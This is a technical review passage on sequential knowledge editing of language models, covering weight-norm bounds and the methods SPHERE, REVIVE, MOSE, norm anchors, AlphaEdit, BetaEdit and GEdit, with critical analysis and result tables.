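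In the table, r_max and k_max are upper limits on the lengths of the residuals and keys, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K0K0ᵀ. The constant a (α in the original) is a lower limit on how much, on average, the keys use each direction.

| Kind of editing | Upper bound on the norm of the weights after t edits |
|---|---|
| History-free | ‖W₀‖ + t · r_max/(2√λ_min) |
| History-regularised | ‖W₀‖ + (1 + log t) · r_max k_max/a |
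| Batch-equivalent | ‖W₀‖ + r_max k_max/a |
| Post-regularised | the bound of its base editor |

The history-free bound holds because no single update can have a norm above r_max/(2√λ_min), however long its key is. In the worst case, all t updates point the same way and their norms add up. With a history term, the matrix in the inverse grows with every edit, so the limit on the s-th update shrinks in proportion to 1/s. The sum of these limits is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which is at most 1 + log t.

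The proof of the logarithmic bound assumes that after s edits, the average of kkᵀ over the edited keys has no eigenvalue below a positive constant a. The experiments don't meet this assumption. s keys span at most s dimensions, and keys in LLaMA-3-8B have 14,336 entries, so with fewer than 14,336 edits the average must have an eigenvalue of zero. The experiments stop at 10,000 edits. The preserved keys still limit the size of each update, but on their own they guarantee only the linear bound. The batch-equivalent bound relies on the same assumption about the edited keys.

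Liu and colleagues give an example that reaches the bounds, but its keys have only one entry. A single edit therefore covers every direction, so the problem that arises with thousands of dimensions does not occur.

The bounds also require the residuals to stay below a fixed length, but the *Norm Anchors* measurements suggest that target values lengthen as the weights grow. If residuals grew in proportion to the weights, the same argument would allow exponential growth for history-free editing and, even granting the assumption about the keys, growth like a power of t for history-regularised editing.

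In the experiments, the weight norm of MEMIT with a history term rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as the edits and the model's sentiment classification failed. Yet 1 + log t rises by less than 2% between 6,000 and 7,000 edits. Liu and colleagues correctly say that such increases do not contradict the theorem, because the limits on keys and residuals can grow with the weights near collapse. But this means the bounds do not predict when collapse will begin.

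The measured order of stability matches the theory. History-free editors failed within a few hundred edits, history-regularised ones lasted for thousands, and batch-equivalent ones remained the most stable over all 10,000. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of layer 4 under batch-equivalent MEMIT rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000.

Liu and colleagues also measured ‖(Wₜ − W₀)K0‖, the square root of the product of the disturbance and the number of sampled keys, and found the same ordering. This is better evidence than the norm of the update because it depends on how the update changes the outputs for ordinary keys, not only on the update's size. They do not report it for the post-regularised methods, where it would be most useful.

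### What the bounds say about post-regularisation

The proof for post-regularised editing assumes that the regularisation step never increases an update's norm. Liu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption that holds for RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit. It certainly holds for RECT, but AdaEdit's rebuilding step can enlarge a batch update. Suppose an update has singular values 2 and 1, with (3, 2, 2)/√17 and (4, −3, −3)/√34 as both its input and its output directions. Keeping one entry per vector turns every direction into (1, 0, 0). The two parts then add up, and the norm rises from 2.24 to 3. PRUNE can also break the assumption if α is too small for σmax.

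Even where the assumption holds, a post-regularised editor that inherits the base editor's upper bound can still perform better than the base editor. Halving every update would halve the linear term, and deleting every update would stop growth. To show that the post-regularised bound can be reached, Liu and colleagues set the strength of the constraint to zero, which leaves the base editor unchanged. Neither the bound nor this argument shows how much a constraint of a given strength helps.

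It also treats the constraint as acting on each new update, while PRUNE acts on the accumulated one, which can change how the weights grow. Suppose σmax is 10 and every edit adds 1 to the same singular value. Without PRUNE, that value would reach 10,000 after 10,000 edits. If PRUNE with α = e were applied after every edit, the value would settle at about 10.1. The weights would stay bounded, as under batch-equivalent editing, but PRUNE would cancel almost all of each new addition and weaken the older ones, so a bounded norm would not mean that the edits had survived.

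Liu and colleagues found the benefit of only a few hundred edits, mentioned in earlier sections, when they added RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and a fourth method, SPHERE, to AlphaEdit without its history term. Stronger constraints reduced the change to the weights but also weakened the edits. Liu and colleagues then added the same methods to AlphaEdit with its history term. Stronger constraints improved locality but gradually reduced editing success, and the overall gain was small compared with batch-equivalent editing.

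It is unclear how closely these versions follow the originals. Liu and colleagues describe a strength setting that runs from the unaltered update to no update, but they give its details only for SPHERE. Neither PRUNE's function nor AdaEdit's rebuilding normally reduces an update to zero. The results are good evidence that constraining each update is a weak substitute for a history term, but weaker evidence about how PRUNE behaves when applied repeatedly to the accumulated change.

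## Protecting the main directions and norms of the original weights

RECT and PRUNE use the original weights, W, only to judge the size of an update. RECT divides each change by the weight it alters, and PRUNE sets its threshold from W's largest singular value. But a post-regularisation step has access to all of W, so it can also compute how much of an update lies along W's main directions. This doesn't require keys, but it helps only if the structure of W is a good indication of where the model's abilities are stored.

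### SPHERE and evenly spread weights

SPHERE weakens the part of an update that lies along the main directions of the pretrained weights. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, start from the idea that the rows of W should point in well-spread directions. Each row computes one number of the layer's output. Scaled to length one, the rows become points ŵᵢ on a sphere, and their hyperspherical energy is

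E = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖ˢ, summed over all pairs of different rows, with s > 0

The energy is low when the rows are evenly spread and high when many of them cluster. Liu and colleagues made 5,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA3-8B with six editing methods. Sharp changes in energy accompanied the drops in editing scores. AlphaEdit maintained its editing scores longest and best preserved the spread of the rows.

Clustering may result from a problem that PRUNE already targets, large singular values in the accumulated update. If one term σpqᵀ dominates that update, every row gains a multiple of the same vector q, and the rows line up along it.

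The paper also proves that a change in energy sets a minimum for the damage to old outputs. However, outputs can change even when the energy does not. For example, multiplying W on the right by a rotation keeps all distances between rows, and so the energy, but changes the output for almost every key. The proof that SPHERE limits the change in energy relies only on the projection making the update smaller. Multiplying the update by a constant below one would do the same, so the theory gives no special reason to protect the main directions.

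To find those directions, SPHERE takes the eigenvectors of WᵀW with the largest eigenvalues, until they account for half of the eigenvalues' total. These are the input directions that W stretches the most. With them as the columns of Q, the constrained update is

g(Δ) = Δ(I − αQQᵀ)

With α = 1, SPHERE removes the update's entire component along the main directions. Liu and colleagues use α = 0.5 with AlphaEdit and 0.8 with other editors. SPHERE modifies the update after the editor has calculated it, which adds 3% to 7% to the editing time.

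Like RECT and AdaEdit, SPHERE changes a in a single-fact update raᵀ. This can reduce side effects relative to the edit, but not necessarily for every key. In the worked example from the previous section, α = 0.8 changes the top row of Δ from (10, −5) to (10.24, −4.41). The edit keeps its strength and the average disturbance falls from 12.5 to 10.7, but the key (1, 2), which had no side effect before, now has one of 1.41.

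SPHERE thus assumes that ordinary keys lie largely along the input directions that W stretches most. Training gives some reason to expect this, since each step of plain gradient descent adds combinations of that step's keys to the rows of W. But Liu and colleagues do not measure how much the two sets of directions overlap.

### What SPHERE achieves

The main experiments add SPHERE to AlphaEdit and make edits in batches of 100. An answer counts only if it is the model's top choice.

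| Model and dataset | Edits | Efficacy: AlphaEdit | Efficacy: with SPHERE | Locality: unedited | Locality: AlphaEdit | Locality: with SPHERE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ZsRE | 15,000 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 38.0 | 28.8 | 45.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, CounterFact | 15,000 | 4.4 | 52.9 | 18.1 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 5,000 | 42.0 | 70.0 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 5,000 | 43.9 | 60.8 | 15.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

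SPHERE raises efficacy in every row, so over a long run of edits the benefit of a less damaged model outweighs any harm to individual edits. Liu and colleagues do not report its effect on a single edit. The locality results are much weaker. On CounterFact, LLaMA3 keeps little more than a quarter of its original locality score. On ZsRE, its score rises above that of the unedited model, so some answers to unrelated questions changed, even if for the better.

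General abilities held up better than neighbouring facts. LLaMA3 kept its original scores in school mathematics, natural language inference and two kinds of question answering through 15,000 edits, while the other editors brought them close to zero.

Liu and colleagues also report that adding SPHERE's projection to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE improves them by 38.71% on average after 3,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3-8B. This is the mean of the gains in efficacy (49.05%), generality (42.64%) and locality (24.44%). The paper calls these relative improvements, but they are probably percentage points, because its other headline gain, 16.41% over AlphaEdit, is exactly the average difference in points between the scores of SPHERE and AlphaEdit.

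Most of the editors in the energy experiment had collapsed well before 3,000 edits, so the 38.71% gap probably comes from comparing working editors with collapsed ones. The gap would presumably be much smaller after a few hundred edits.

SPHERE improved MEMIT at every setting of α and of the share of directions it protects, so the method is robust. But the choice of directions may not be the reason it works, because Liu and colleagues did not compare it with shrinking the whole update equally or with weakening the same number of random directions.

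### Evidence that abilities depend on the main directions

In their spectral study of January 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether general abilities depend on W's strongest singular directions. They rebuilt the weight matrices of LLaMA3-8B from only the strongest directions. Keeping those that make up the top 5% of the singular values' total recovered about 62.6% of the model's original performance on four language-understanding tasks. Three of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a damaged model that still answers in the right format could keep a good part of its score by guessing.

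Their experiment with random changes of equal norm, described in the section on PRUNE, is better evidence because it holds the size of the change fixed. However, when the changes affect chosen input directions, changing the strongest directions may do more harm simply because ordinary keys use them more. In that case C, which records how keys are spread, would be a better guide than W.

The appendix includes a version of the experiment that avoids this problem. Its random changes respond to all of W's input directions but move the output only along a chosen group of output directions. For any given key, the output then moves equally far on average, whichever group is chosen. Changes along the strongest output directions still did far more harm. So the harm depends on the direction in which the output moves as well as the distance, and the average disturbance tr(ΔCΔᵀ) measures only the distance.

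Each group accounts for an equal share of the sum of the singular values, so the group with the largest singular values contains the fewest directions, and the changes to it are the most concentrated. Groups with equal numbers of directions would have given a cleaner comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the main directions over 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 batches. The individual directions gradually turned away from their original positions and were nearly perpendicular to them by the end. Editing scores and general abilities fell rapidly after the tenth batch, but the strongest part of the matrix as a whole changed sharply only after about the fifteenth, so the timing only partly fits the idea that changes in the main directions caused the decline.

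Zhang and colleagues argue from these results that RECT acts at the wrong level, because abilities depend on mappings from input directions to output directions, not on individual weights. A mapping σpqᵀ is normally spread over the whole matrix, so no selection of entries can protect it. Deleting entries can even push an update back into a direction it had avoided, as in the earlier (1, −0.9) example.

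### REVIVE: a filter on both sides

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, computes the singular value decomposition of W and writes the update as a sum of mappings between its directions:

Δ = Σ cᵢⱼpᵢqⱼᵀ, with cᵢⱼ = pᵢᵀΔqⱼ

It then deletes every term that involves one of the k strongest input or output directions. If P and Q now hold those k output and input directions, the result is

g(Δ) = (I − PPᵀ) Δ (I − QQᵀ)

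By default, k is the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to at least 10% of the total. Unlike SPHERE, REVIVE also protects output directions and completely removes the part of the update that lies in the protected directions.

This guarantees that the edited matrix still sends each protected direction qᵢ exactly to σᵢpᵢ. But an ordinary key mixes many directions, and the guarantee covers only its protected part. Zhang and colleagues report that the strongest directions stayed perfectly aligned with the originals throughout editing. The construction ensures this, at least until another direction becomes stronger than the protected ones, so the result is not independent evidence for the theory.

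REVIVE decomposes the current matrix before each update, so it also protects any direction that earlier edits have made strong enough, and later edits cannot enlarge that direction. This may help explain why the weights grow so little with REVIVE. Over 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the norm of one edited layer rose from 106 to 163 with REVIVE, compared with 20,947 with MEMIT alone.

REVIVE filters a finished update, as "post-hoc regularization" does, although Zhang and colleagues contrast the two. An edit therefore loses any part that lies along a protected output direction. The table shows this drawback on LLaMA3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits, made with MEMIT in batches of 100.

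| Share of the singular values' total protected | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MEMIT alone) | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| 5% | 94.5 | 86.0 | 59.7 |
| 10% | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| 20% | 94.6 | 78.4 | 66.2 |
| 30% | 88.9 | 67.6 | 71.9 |

MEMIT has collapsed by this point, so protecting even a small share helps greatly. Beyond 10%, more protection improves locality but weakens the edits, and generality falls well before efficacy does.

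At the default setting, locality is still 27 points below the unedited model's 89.7, but general abilities hold up better. Averaged over the editors that Zhang and colleagues combined with REVIVE, the models kept 86.34% of their scores on language-understanding tasks after 10,000 edits, whereas scores with MEMIT and RECT alone were near zero after 3,000. A plausible reason locality suffers more is that similar subjects, such as Darrieux and Blum, have keys that also overlap in W's weaker directions, where REVIVE is designed to put edits.

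The results also support the criticism of RECT. With REVIVE added, RECT reaches an efficacy of 92.7 on CounterFact and 84.2 on ZsRE, compared with 95.6 and 83.5 for MEMIT with REVIVE. On GPT-J, RECT scores lower than MEMIT on both datasets. Deleting small entries therefore seems to add little once the main directions are protected.

REVIVE also works with MEND, whose updates do not involve C. After 1,000 single-fact CounterFact edits to GPT-J, it raised MEND's efficacy from 46.1 to 86.6, but generality rose only from 46.4 to 50.8. PRUNE helped MEND much less on LLaMA-2. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that a constraint's effect depends on which directions it protects as well as how large it allows them to become.

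### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* introduces MOSE, which replaces the weight matrix W with RW, where R is an orthogonal matrix. R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so RW has the same singular values as W. The weight matrix therefore keeps the same norm and condition number after any number of edits. Some of the researchers behind RECT and PRUNE also worked on MOSE.

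The constraint is part of the calculation. MOSE finds the orthogonal R that minimises

λ‖RWK0 − WK0‖² + ‖RWK1 − V1‖²

This is MEMIT's trade-off between old and new knowledge, restricted to rotations and reflections. To solve it, MOSE puts the current outputs in a matrix A = [√λWK0, WK1] and the desired outputs in B = [√λWK0, V1]. If BAᵀ has the singular value decomposition SΣTᵀ, the best choice is R = STᵀ.

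MOSE assumes that a model keeps its abilities as long as editing preserves these numerical properties of the matrix. If a rising condition number causes the damage, as PRUNE hypothesises, MOSE should prevent it. The reported results are consistent with this. After 4,000 single-fact CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, MOSE had an efficacy of 98.9, a generality of 98.6 and a locality of 89.7, compared with 90.2, 82.6 and 78.3 for AlphaEdit. Models edited with MOSE kept 95.73% of their general abilities.

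A constant condition number cannot be enough to preserve a model's abilities. The paper multiplies W by a series of random orthogonal matrices to show that its norm and condition number do not change. It does not test the model's abilities afterwards, but they would almost certainly suffer, because every output of the layer would point in a random direction. MOSE prevents this with its K0 term, which keeps old outputs close to their original values.

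The experiment also can't show that the condition number matters more than other properties, because MOSE leaves every singular value and the length of every output unchanged. MOSE chooses a layer for each fact and edits that layer and its two neighbours, which improved its scores in a separate test. A clearer test would keep this choice of layers and the same objective but allow any matrix as the update.

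The absolute scores also call for caution because they can differ widely between papers. On ZsRE, the MOSE paper reports an efficacy of 85.1% for PRUNE after 4,000 single-fact edits to LLaMA3-8B, while Zhang and colleagues report 0% on the same model and dataset after 3,000.

A comparison in the appendix is more informative about unrelated behaviour than the condition number, because it examines the layer's outputs for keys from other tasks. After 1,000 edits, these outputs had moved far from their original values with RECT but stayed close to them with MOSE. However, the comparison shows only a two-dimensional projection.

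Rotation cannot change the length of an output or the angle between two outputs, so the layer can produce a target v* exactly only if v* is as long as the old value. It also cannot separate two keys that W maps to the same output, because RW also maps them to a single output. ROME can separate them because its update acts on the keys. These limits should make some edits harder, yet MOSE's reported efficacy is the highest in its comparison. The added freedom from editing three layers may compensate.

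### Norm anchors

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* addresses the growth of the weights at an earlier point. To break the loop in which larger weights and longer target values reinforce each other, Liu and colleagues rescale each target before the editor computes its update:

v* ← τv*/‖v*‖

The anchor, τ, is the typical length of a target value in the unedited model, estimated from 1,000 trial edits. It is about 5.3 for Llama-3 and 63 for GPT-J. The anchor fixes the length of the value each edit writes, but it does not fix the norm of W or cap the size of the update. τ replaces ‖v_new‖ in the previous section's formula for weight growth, so an edit enlarges the weights if the old value is shorter than τ and shrinks them if it is longer. Since old values lengthen as the weights grow, the norm of W should settle at a finite level.

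Norm anchors rely only on the assumption that the rest of the model works best when the edited layer's values stay near their usual length, whereas SPHERE and REVIVE rely on an assumption about which directions hold the model's abilities. Norm anchors act before the solver, so they are not post-regularisation, but they can be combined with it.

In the *Norm Anchors* experiments, an editor counts as collapsed when the harmonic mean of its three CounterFact scores falls to 60 or below. The table gives the number of single-fact edits made by the first checkpoint where this happened.

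| Editor | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with anchor | GPT-J | GPT-J with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none by 20,877 | 17,000 | none by 20,877 |

The anchor delays collapse for every editor, which is good evidence that growing target values cause part of the damage. They can't be the whole cause, because MEMIT with the anchor still fails after 1,500 edits on Llama-3. Only AlphaEdit, which also protects sampled keys, lasts through the full dataset. PRUNE collapses at the same checkpoints as plain MEMIT in all four columns, and RECT lasts longer than MEMIT only on GPT-J.

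After all 20,877 edits to Llama-3, AlphaEdit with the anchor had an efficacy of 98.0, compared with 66.3 without it. Most of the general abilities that Liu and colleagues tested remained stable, though the model became noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases. Locality was 60.4, well below the unedited model's 89.8.

The anchor does little harm to individual edits. In 1,000 separate MEMIT edits to Llama-3, efficacy was 98.2 with and without the anchor, and generality rose from 80.3 to 82.1. But among the quarter of edits whose targets the anchor shortened most, generality fell from 90.8 to 88.0. Varying the length τ from 4.6 to 6.0 changed AlphaEdit's overall score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

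The order of edits matters more. When the edits with the largest updates came first, MEMIT with the anchor scored 68.6 after 1,000 edits, compared with 80.3 in the usual order.

For a single MEMIT edit, locality was 88.7 without the anchor and 88.6 with it. This is expected, since rescaling the target changes r in the update raᵀ but not a.

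## Building the constraint into the calculation

SPHERE and REVIVE remove protected directions from a finished update. An editor can also rule those directions out before it solves for the update, and the order affects the result. Suppose an edit has the key (1, 1). In the smallest update that makes the edit in full, each row is a multiple of (0.5, 0.5). If a later step deletes the first entry to protect keys like (1, 0), a row of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5) and the edit loses half its strength. An editor that rules out the first entry from the start gets (0, 1) instead, which protects the same keys and still makes the whole edit.

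However, the second entry is now twice as large, which doubles the side effect on a key like (0, 1). If the edited key were (1, 0), no update could both make the edit and protect that direction.

### AlphaEdit: editing where preserved keys barely vary

AlphaEdit looks for directions in which the preserved keys K0 have no component, and makes its edits only there. To find them, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K0K0ᵀ. For an eigenvector u of length one with eigenvalue λ,

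‖K0ᵀu‖² = uᵀK0K0ᵀu = λ

The left side adds up the squared components of all the preserved keys along u. If λ is zero, no preserved key has any component in that direction. With all such eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Û, the projection P = ÛÛᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in these directions and deletes the rest. It therefore deletes every preserved key completely, so PK0 = 0. For any Δ,

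(W + ΔP)K0 = WK0 + ΔPK0 = WK0

The layer's outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly as they were, however large Δ is and however many such updates follow.

This removes the need for MEMIT's penalty on changes to old outputs. AlphaEdit instead minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K1 − V1‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKp‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second keeps the update small. The third protects the keys Kp of earlier edits, which is AlphaEdit's version of the history term. The solution is

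ΔP = RK1ᵀP(KpKpᵀP + K1K1ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where R is the residual, as in MEMIT. P depends only on K0, so an editor can compute it once and reuse it for every edit.

### Why the guarantee is only approximate

In practice K0K0ᵀ has no eigenvalue of exactly zero. Taken literally, the method would leave no direction to edit in. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. The disturbance to old outputs is then

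‖ΔPK0‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖² ≤ 0.01‖ΔP‖²

with the sum running over the directions in Û. This is the same kind of ceiling as the one for post-regularisation, but with a far smaller multiplier. It still rises with the size of the accumulated update. If 100 equal updates point the same way, their sum is 100 times as large as one of them and the squared disturbance is 10,000 times as large.

In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues measured this leakage over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. It grew steadily under AlphaEdit, with or without the history term, and was often greater than under MEMIT. MEMIT slightly penalises changes along weakly used directions, whereas AlphaEdit applies only its general penalty on size to them.

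In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the projection keeps AlphaEdit stable. They removed AlphaEdit's history term and asked the model to remember only the latest edits. LLaMA-3 lost the ability to write, although the task should have been easy if the projection kept AlphaEdit stable. When prompted about the language Karl Lachmann spoke, the model produced a string of brackets and the names of countries and cities.

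Wang and colleagues then restored the K0 terms that AlphaEdit drops on the assumption that PK0 = 0. After editing, the model's sentiment classification score was 0.846 with these terms and zero without them; before editing, it was 0.831. One term penalises new disturbance, and the other measures how far the outputs have already drifted from V0 and pulls them back. Because the experiment restored both together, it does not show how much each contributes.

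BetaEdit restores only the penalty, adding λ₁‖(W + ΔP)K0 − V0‖² to AlphaEdit's objective. Its solution assumes that the current weights still produce V0, so it does not correct earlier drift. Even so, a large enough penalty prevented collapse on LLaMA3. With λ₁ at 0 or 10, efficacy and locality were close to zero after 5,000 edits. Larger values avoided this, but a λ₁ of 10,000 constrained the model enough to weaken the edits.

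### The history term

Adding the keys of earlier edits to MEMIT's matrix gives, for one fact at a time,

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + Σₛ₍ₛ₎kₛkₛᵀ + λK0K0ᵀ)⁻¹, with the sum over all s < t

The new term penalises changes to the outputs for edited keys, just as λK0K0ᵀ does for ordinary text. The editor stores only a running total of kkᵀ, so storage does not grow with the number of edits.

The history term also protects general abilities. This is harder to explain than the protection one would expect for earlier edits, because general abilities depend on other keys. Liu and colleagues report that after 2,000 single-fact edits, LLaMA3 scored 59.8 on the MMLU multiple-choice exams with the history term and 10.0 without it.

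Liu and colleagues offer a theorem in BetaEdit as an explanation. They assume that no two updates conflict, meaning that no pair has a negative inner product, and conclude that the accumulated update is always smaller with the history term. They argue that the term steers each new update away from the keys of earlier edits, which reduces the inner products and therefore the size of the total update.

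As an extreme case, suppose that λK0K0ᵀ is the identity matrix and that 100 edits all have the same key and the same residual, each of length one. Without the history term, each update has size 1/2 and the total is 50. With it, the sizes are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total is only 4.2.

However, the theorem's assumption is not quite sufficient. Suppose λK0K0ᵀ has 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and two edits have the keys (1, 3) and (1, −1), each with a residual of 1. The first update is (0.17, 0.25) with or without the history term. The second is (0.50, −0.25) without it and (0.55, −0.19) with it. The two updates don't conflict in either case, yet their total has length 0.67 without the history term and 0.72 with it. The total is larger because the history term keeps the second edit from undoing part of the first. The theorem's conclusion still usually holds, and Liu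 and colleagues measured smaller accumulated updates with the history term throughout their 2,000 edits.

They also tried restraining MEMIT in three other ways: doubling λ from 15,000 to 30,000, replacing the earlier edits' keys with those of random subjects, and applying RECT. Each slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but reduced editing performance more than the history term did. The random keys are the most informative control, because they strengthen the constraint without protecting the directions that earlier edits used. The history term's advantage therefore comes at least partly from protecting the earlier edits' keys in particular.

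BetaEdit extends this protection by recomputing P, every 1,000 edits by default, so that it excludes directions used by earlier edits as well as by ordinary text. Removing the recomputation reduced efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits from 89.0 to zero on LLaMA3, but only from 96.6 to 96.2 on GPT-J.

The history term works much less well when keys overlap heavily. Liu and colleagues compared the usual key, taken from the subject's name, with one taken from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". The table gives efficacy on LLaMA3 with CounterFact.

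| Key taken from | History term | 300 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | no | 79.7 | 0 |
| Subject | yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |
| End of prompt | no | 26.3 | 0 |
| End of prompt | yes | 54.7 | 0 |

This problem mostly doesn't arise in CounterFact and ZsRE because each edit has a different subject, but in practice someone may want to correct several facts about the same person.

### When a sequence adds up to a single batch

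*The Labyrinth and the Thread* gives a second explanation of the history term. Wang and colleagues argue that sequential editing is stable when its updates add up to the same total change as editing all the facts in a single batch. They call this alignment.

The history term achieves this exactly if the target values are fixed. Let Dₜ be the total update from editing the first t facts in one batch, and let Aₜ = λK0K0ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ. MEMIT's solution for the batch satisfies

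DₜAₜ = Σ (vₛ − W₀kₛ)kₛᵀ, summed over the first t facts

Subtracting the same equation for t − 1 facts and rearranging gives

(Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁)Aₜ = (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The step from one batch solution to the next is therefore the history-term update, with the residual measured from the current weights. Wang and colleagues prove this for AlphaEdit and for a wider family of methods that includes MEMIT with a history term and no projection.

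*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* is compatible with this, even though Liu and colleagues treat the history term as insufficient and add a correction to make sequential editing equivalent to a batch. They need the correction because they measure the residual from the original weights, vₜ − W₀kₜ. The correction subtracts Dₜ₋₁kₜ, the change that earlier edits have already made to this output, which gives the residual in the equation above. In the extreme case of 100 edits with one key, measuring from the original weights every time gives the total of 4.2. If all 100 edits share a fixed target and the residual accounts for earlier edits, the total is 0.99, the same as for a batch.

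The two approaches still differ in their targets, which Wang and colleagues recompute after each edit and the algorithm in *Rethinking* takes from the original model. The source matters because the equivalence holds for any targets, including bad ones. If target values lengthen as the weights grow, as in the *Norm Anchors* measurements, the updates still add up to a batch solution, but for a batch with abnormally long targets. Alignment therefore does not guarantee stability. AlphaEdit is aligned by Wang and colleagues' definition, yet it collapsed on Llama-3 in the *Norm Anchors* experiments unless an anchor fixed the length of its targets.

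A step such as RECT breaks the alignment, because the update it keeps differs from the one the solver computed. Wang and colleagues correct for this by recording the difference and including it in the next calculation:

Δₜ = (RₜKₜᵀ − Eₜ₋₁)Cₜ⁻¹, with Eₜ = (g(Δₜ) − Δₜ)Cₜ

Here Cₜ is the full matrix of preserved and edited keys, and g is RECT or PRUNE. The solver adds whatever g removes at one step to the update it computes at the next. If RECT deletes the same small entry repeatedly, the deleted amounts accumulate until the entry is large enough to keep. After the last edit, the model differs from the batch solution only by what g has removed and the solver has not yet restored.

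The main experiments add 2,000 facts in batches of 100. The table shows the CounterFact results as Wang and colleagues removed the error correction, then the history term.

| Method | History term | Error correction | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRUNE | yes | yes | 99.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |
| PRUNE | yes | no | 99.8 | 95.2 | 80.2 |
| PRUNE | no | no | 56.3 | 53.9 | 48.2 |
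| RECT | yes | yes | 99.9 | 94.3 | 81.6 |
| RECT | yes | no | 97.0 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| RECT | no | no | 60.4 | 58.4 | 46.8 |

AlphaEdit also scored poorly without alignment, according to Wang and colleagues' conference slides. Most of the difference comes from the history term, since both RECT and PRUNE fall close to chance without it. When the term is included, PRUNE changes almost nothing, because the updates rarely contain singular values above the largest one in the original weights.

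RECT still has an effect when the history term is present. Without the error correction, its locality is about three points higher but its generality is eleven points lower, as one would expect from deleting part of an update. The correction removes both the gain and the loss by restoring most of what RECT deleted, so the strong scores of corrected RECT are not evidence that RECT itself helps.

Wang and colleagues conclude that regularisation is unnecessary once editing is aligned. Their main experiments support this for 20 weight updates, and the slides also report stability over 10,000 edits. But in the *Rethinking* and *BetaEdit* experiments, which add one fact at a time and so require thousands of updates, editors with only a history term often collapse.

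### GEdit: how much of an edit gets through

GEdit, the method in Liu and colleagues' *Geometry-Aware* paper, protects some directions completely and penalises changes in the others. It takes the main directions of the keys from ordinary text, in order of importance, until they account for a set share of the variance, such as 85%. These form the core subspace. With the remaining directions as the columns of M, the update is

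Δ = RK1ᵀM(Mᵀ(K1K1ᵀ + μD̄)M)⁻¹Mᵀ

so it has no effect on any input in the core. D̄ estimates how strongly ordinary keys use each entry outside the core, and μ sets how heavily GEdit penalises changes there. To keep the model simple, D̄ leaves out most correlations between entries.

SPHERE and REVIVE also protect main directions, but they infer them from W. GEdit measures them in the keys, so it does not depend on the main directions of W matching those of the keys. AlphaEdit also measures them in the keys, but it excludes every direction above a very low threshold and treats the rest equally.

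In some parts of a 10,000-edit run, GEdit changed the outputs for K0 more in total than HSE, the version of MEMIT with a history term, yet GEdit had better locality. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the protected core. The two methods also set μ differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it shows that a smaller average disturbance does not guarantee better locality.

GEdit sets μ separately for each edit, using a measure of how easy the edit is. The reasoning is clearest for a single MEMIT edit with key k and residual r, writing C for K0K0ᵀ without the factor μ. The update is Δ = rxᵀ, where x solves

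(μC + kkᵀ)x = k

The edited output moves by Δk = (xᵀk)r, so f = xᵀk is the fraction of the intended change that the edit achieves. Moving the kkᵀ term to the other side gives μCx = (1 − f)k, and therefore x = (1 − f)(μC)⁻¹k. Multiplying by kᵀ gives

f = (1 − f)E, with E = kᵀC⁻¹k/μ

and hence f = E/(1 + E), the fraction given for MEMIT in the first section. Liu and colleagues call E the editability. It is high when the key lies in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, or when μ is small. An edit with E = 1 achieves half of the intended change, and one with E = 9 achieves 90%. The same formula holds for GEdit and AlphaEdit with their own versions of E, which is why a suitable μ is about 10 for AlphaEdit but 15,000 for MEMIT.

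The cost follows from the same equations. The disturbance to ordinary outputs is

‖ΔK0‖² = ‖r‖²xᵀCx = f²‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

For a given key, the full edit causes four times as much disturbance as half of it. The denominator also makes the disturbance much larger for some keys than for others. In the earlier example, where C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, half of an edit causes a disturbance of about 0.25‖r‖² for the key (1, 1) but 25‖r‖² for the key (1, 0).

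With a fixed μ, hard edits mostly fail and easy ones are stronger than they need to be. In 10,000 CounterFact edits with μ = 15,000, Liu and colleagues found that edits with low editability often failed but did little harm to locality, while those with high editability usually succeeded and did more harm. The greater harm is probably because the locality prompts are about similar subjects. If Blum's key is close to Darrieux's, his output shifts by nearly the same fraction f as hers, even when ordinary text is hardly affected. The average disturbance does not explain the greater harm, because at a fixed μ it is greatest at E = 1 and falls beyond that.

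GEdit chooses μ so that every edit has the same editability c. With c = 2, each edit achieves two thirds of the intended change. This can be enough because the target values usually make the new answer far more probable than it needs to be. However, hard edits disturb ordinary outputs more than they would at a fixed μ.

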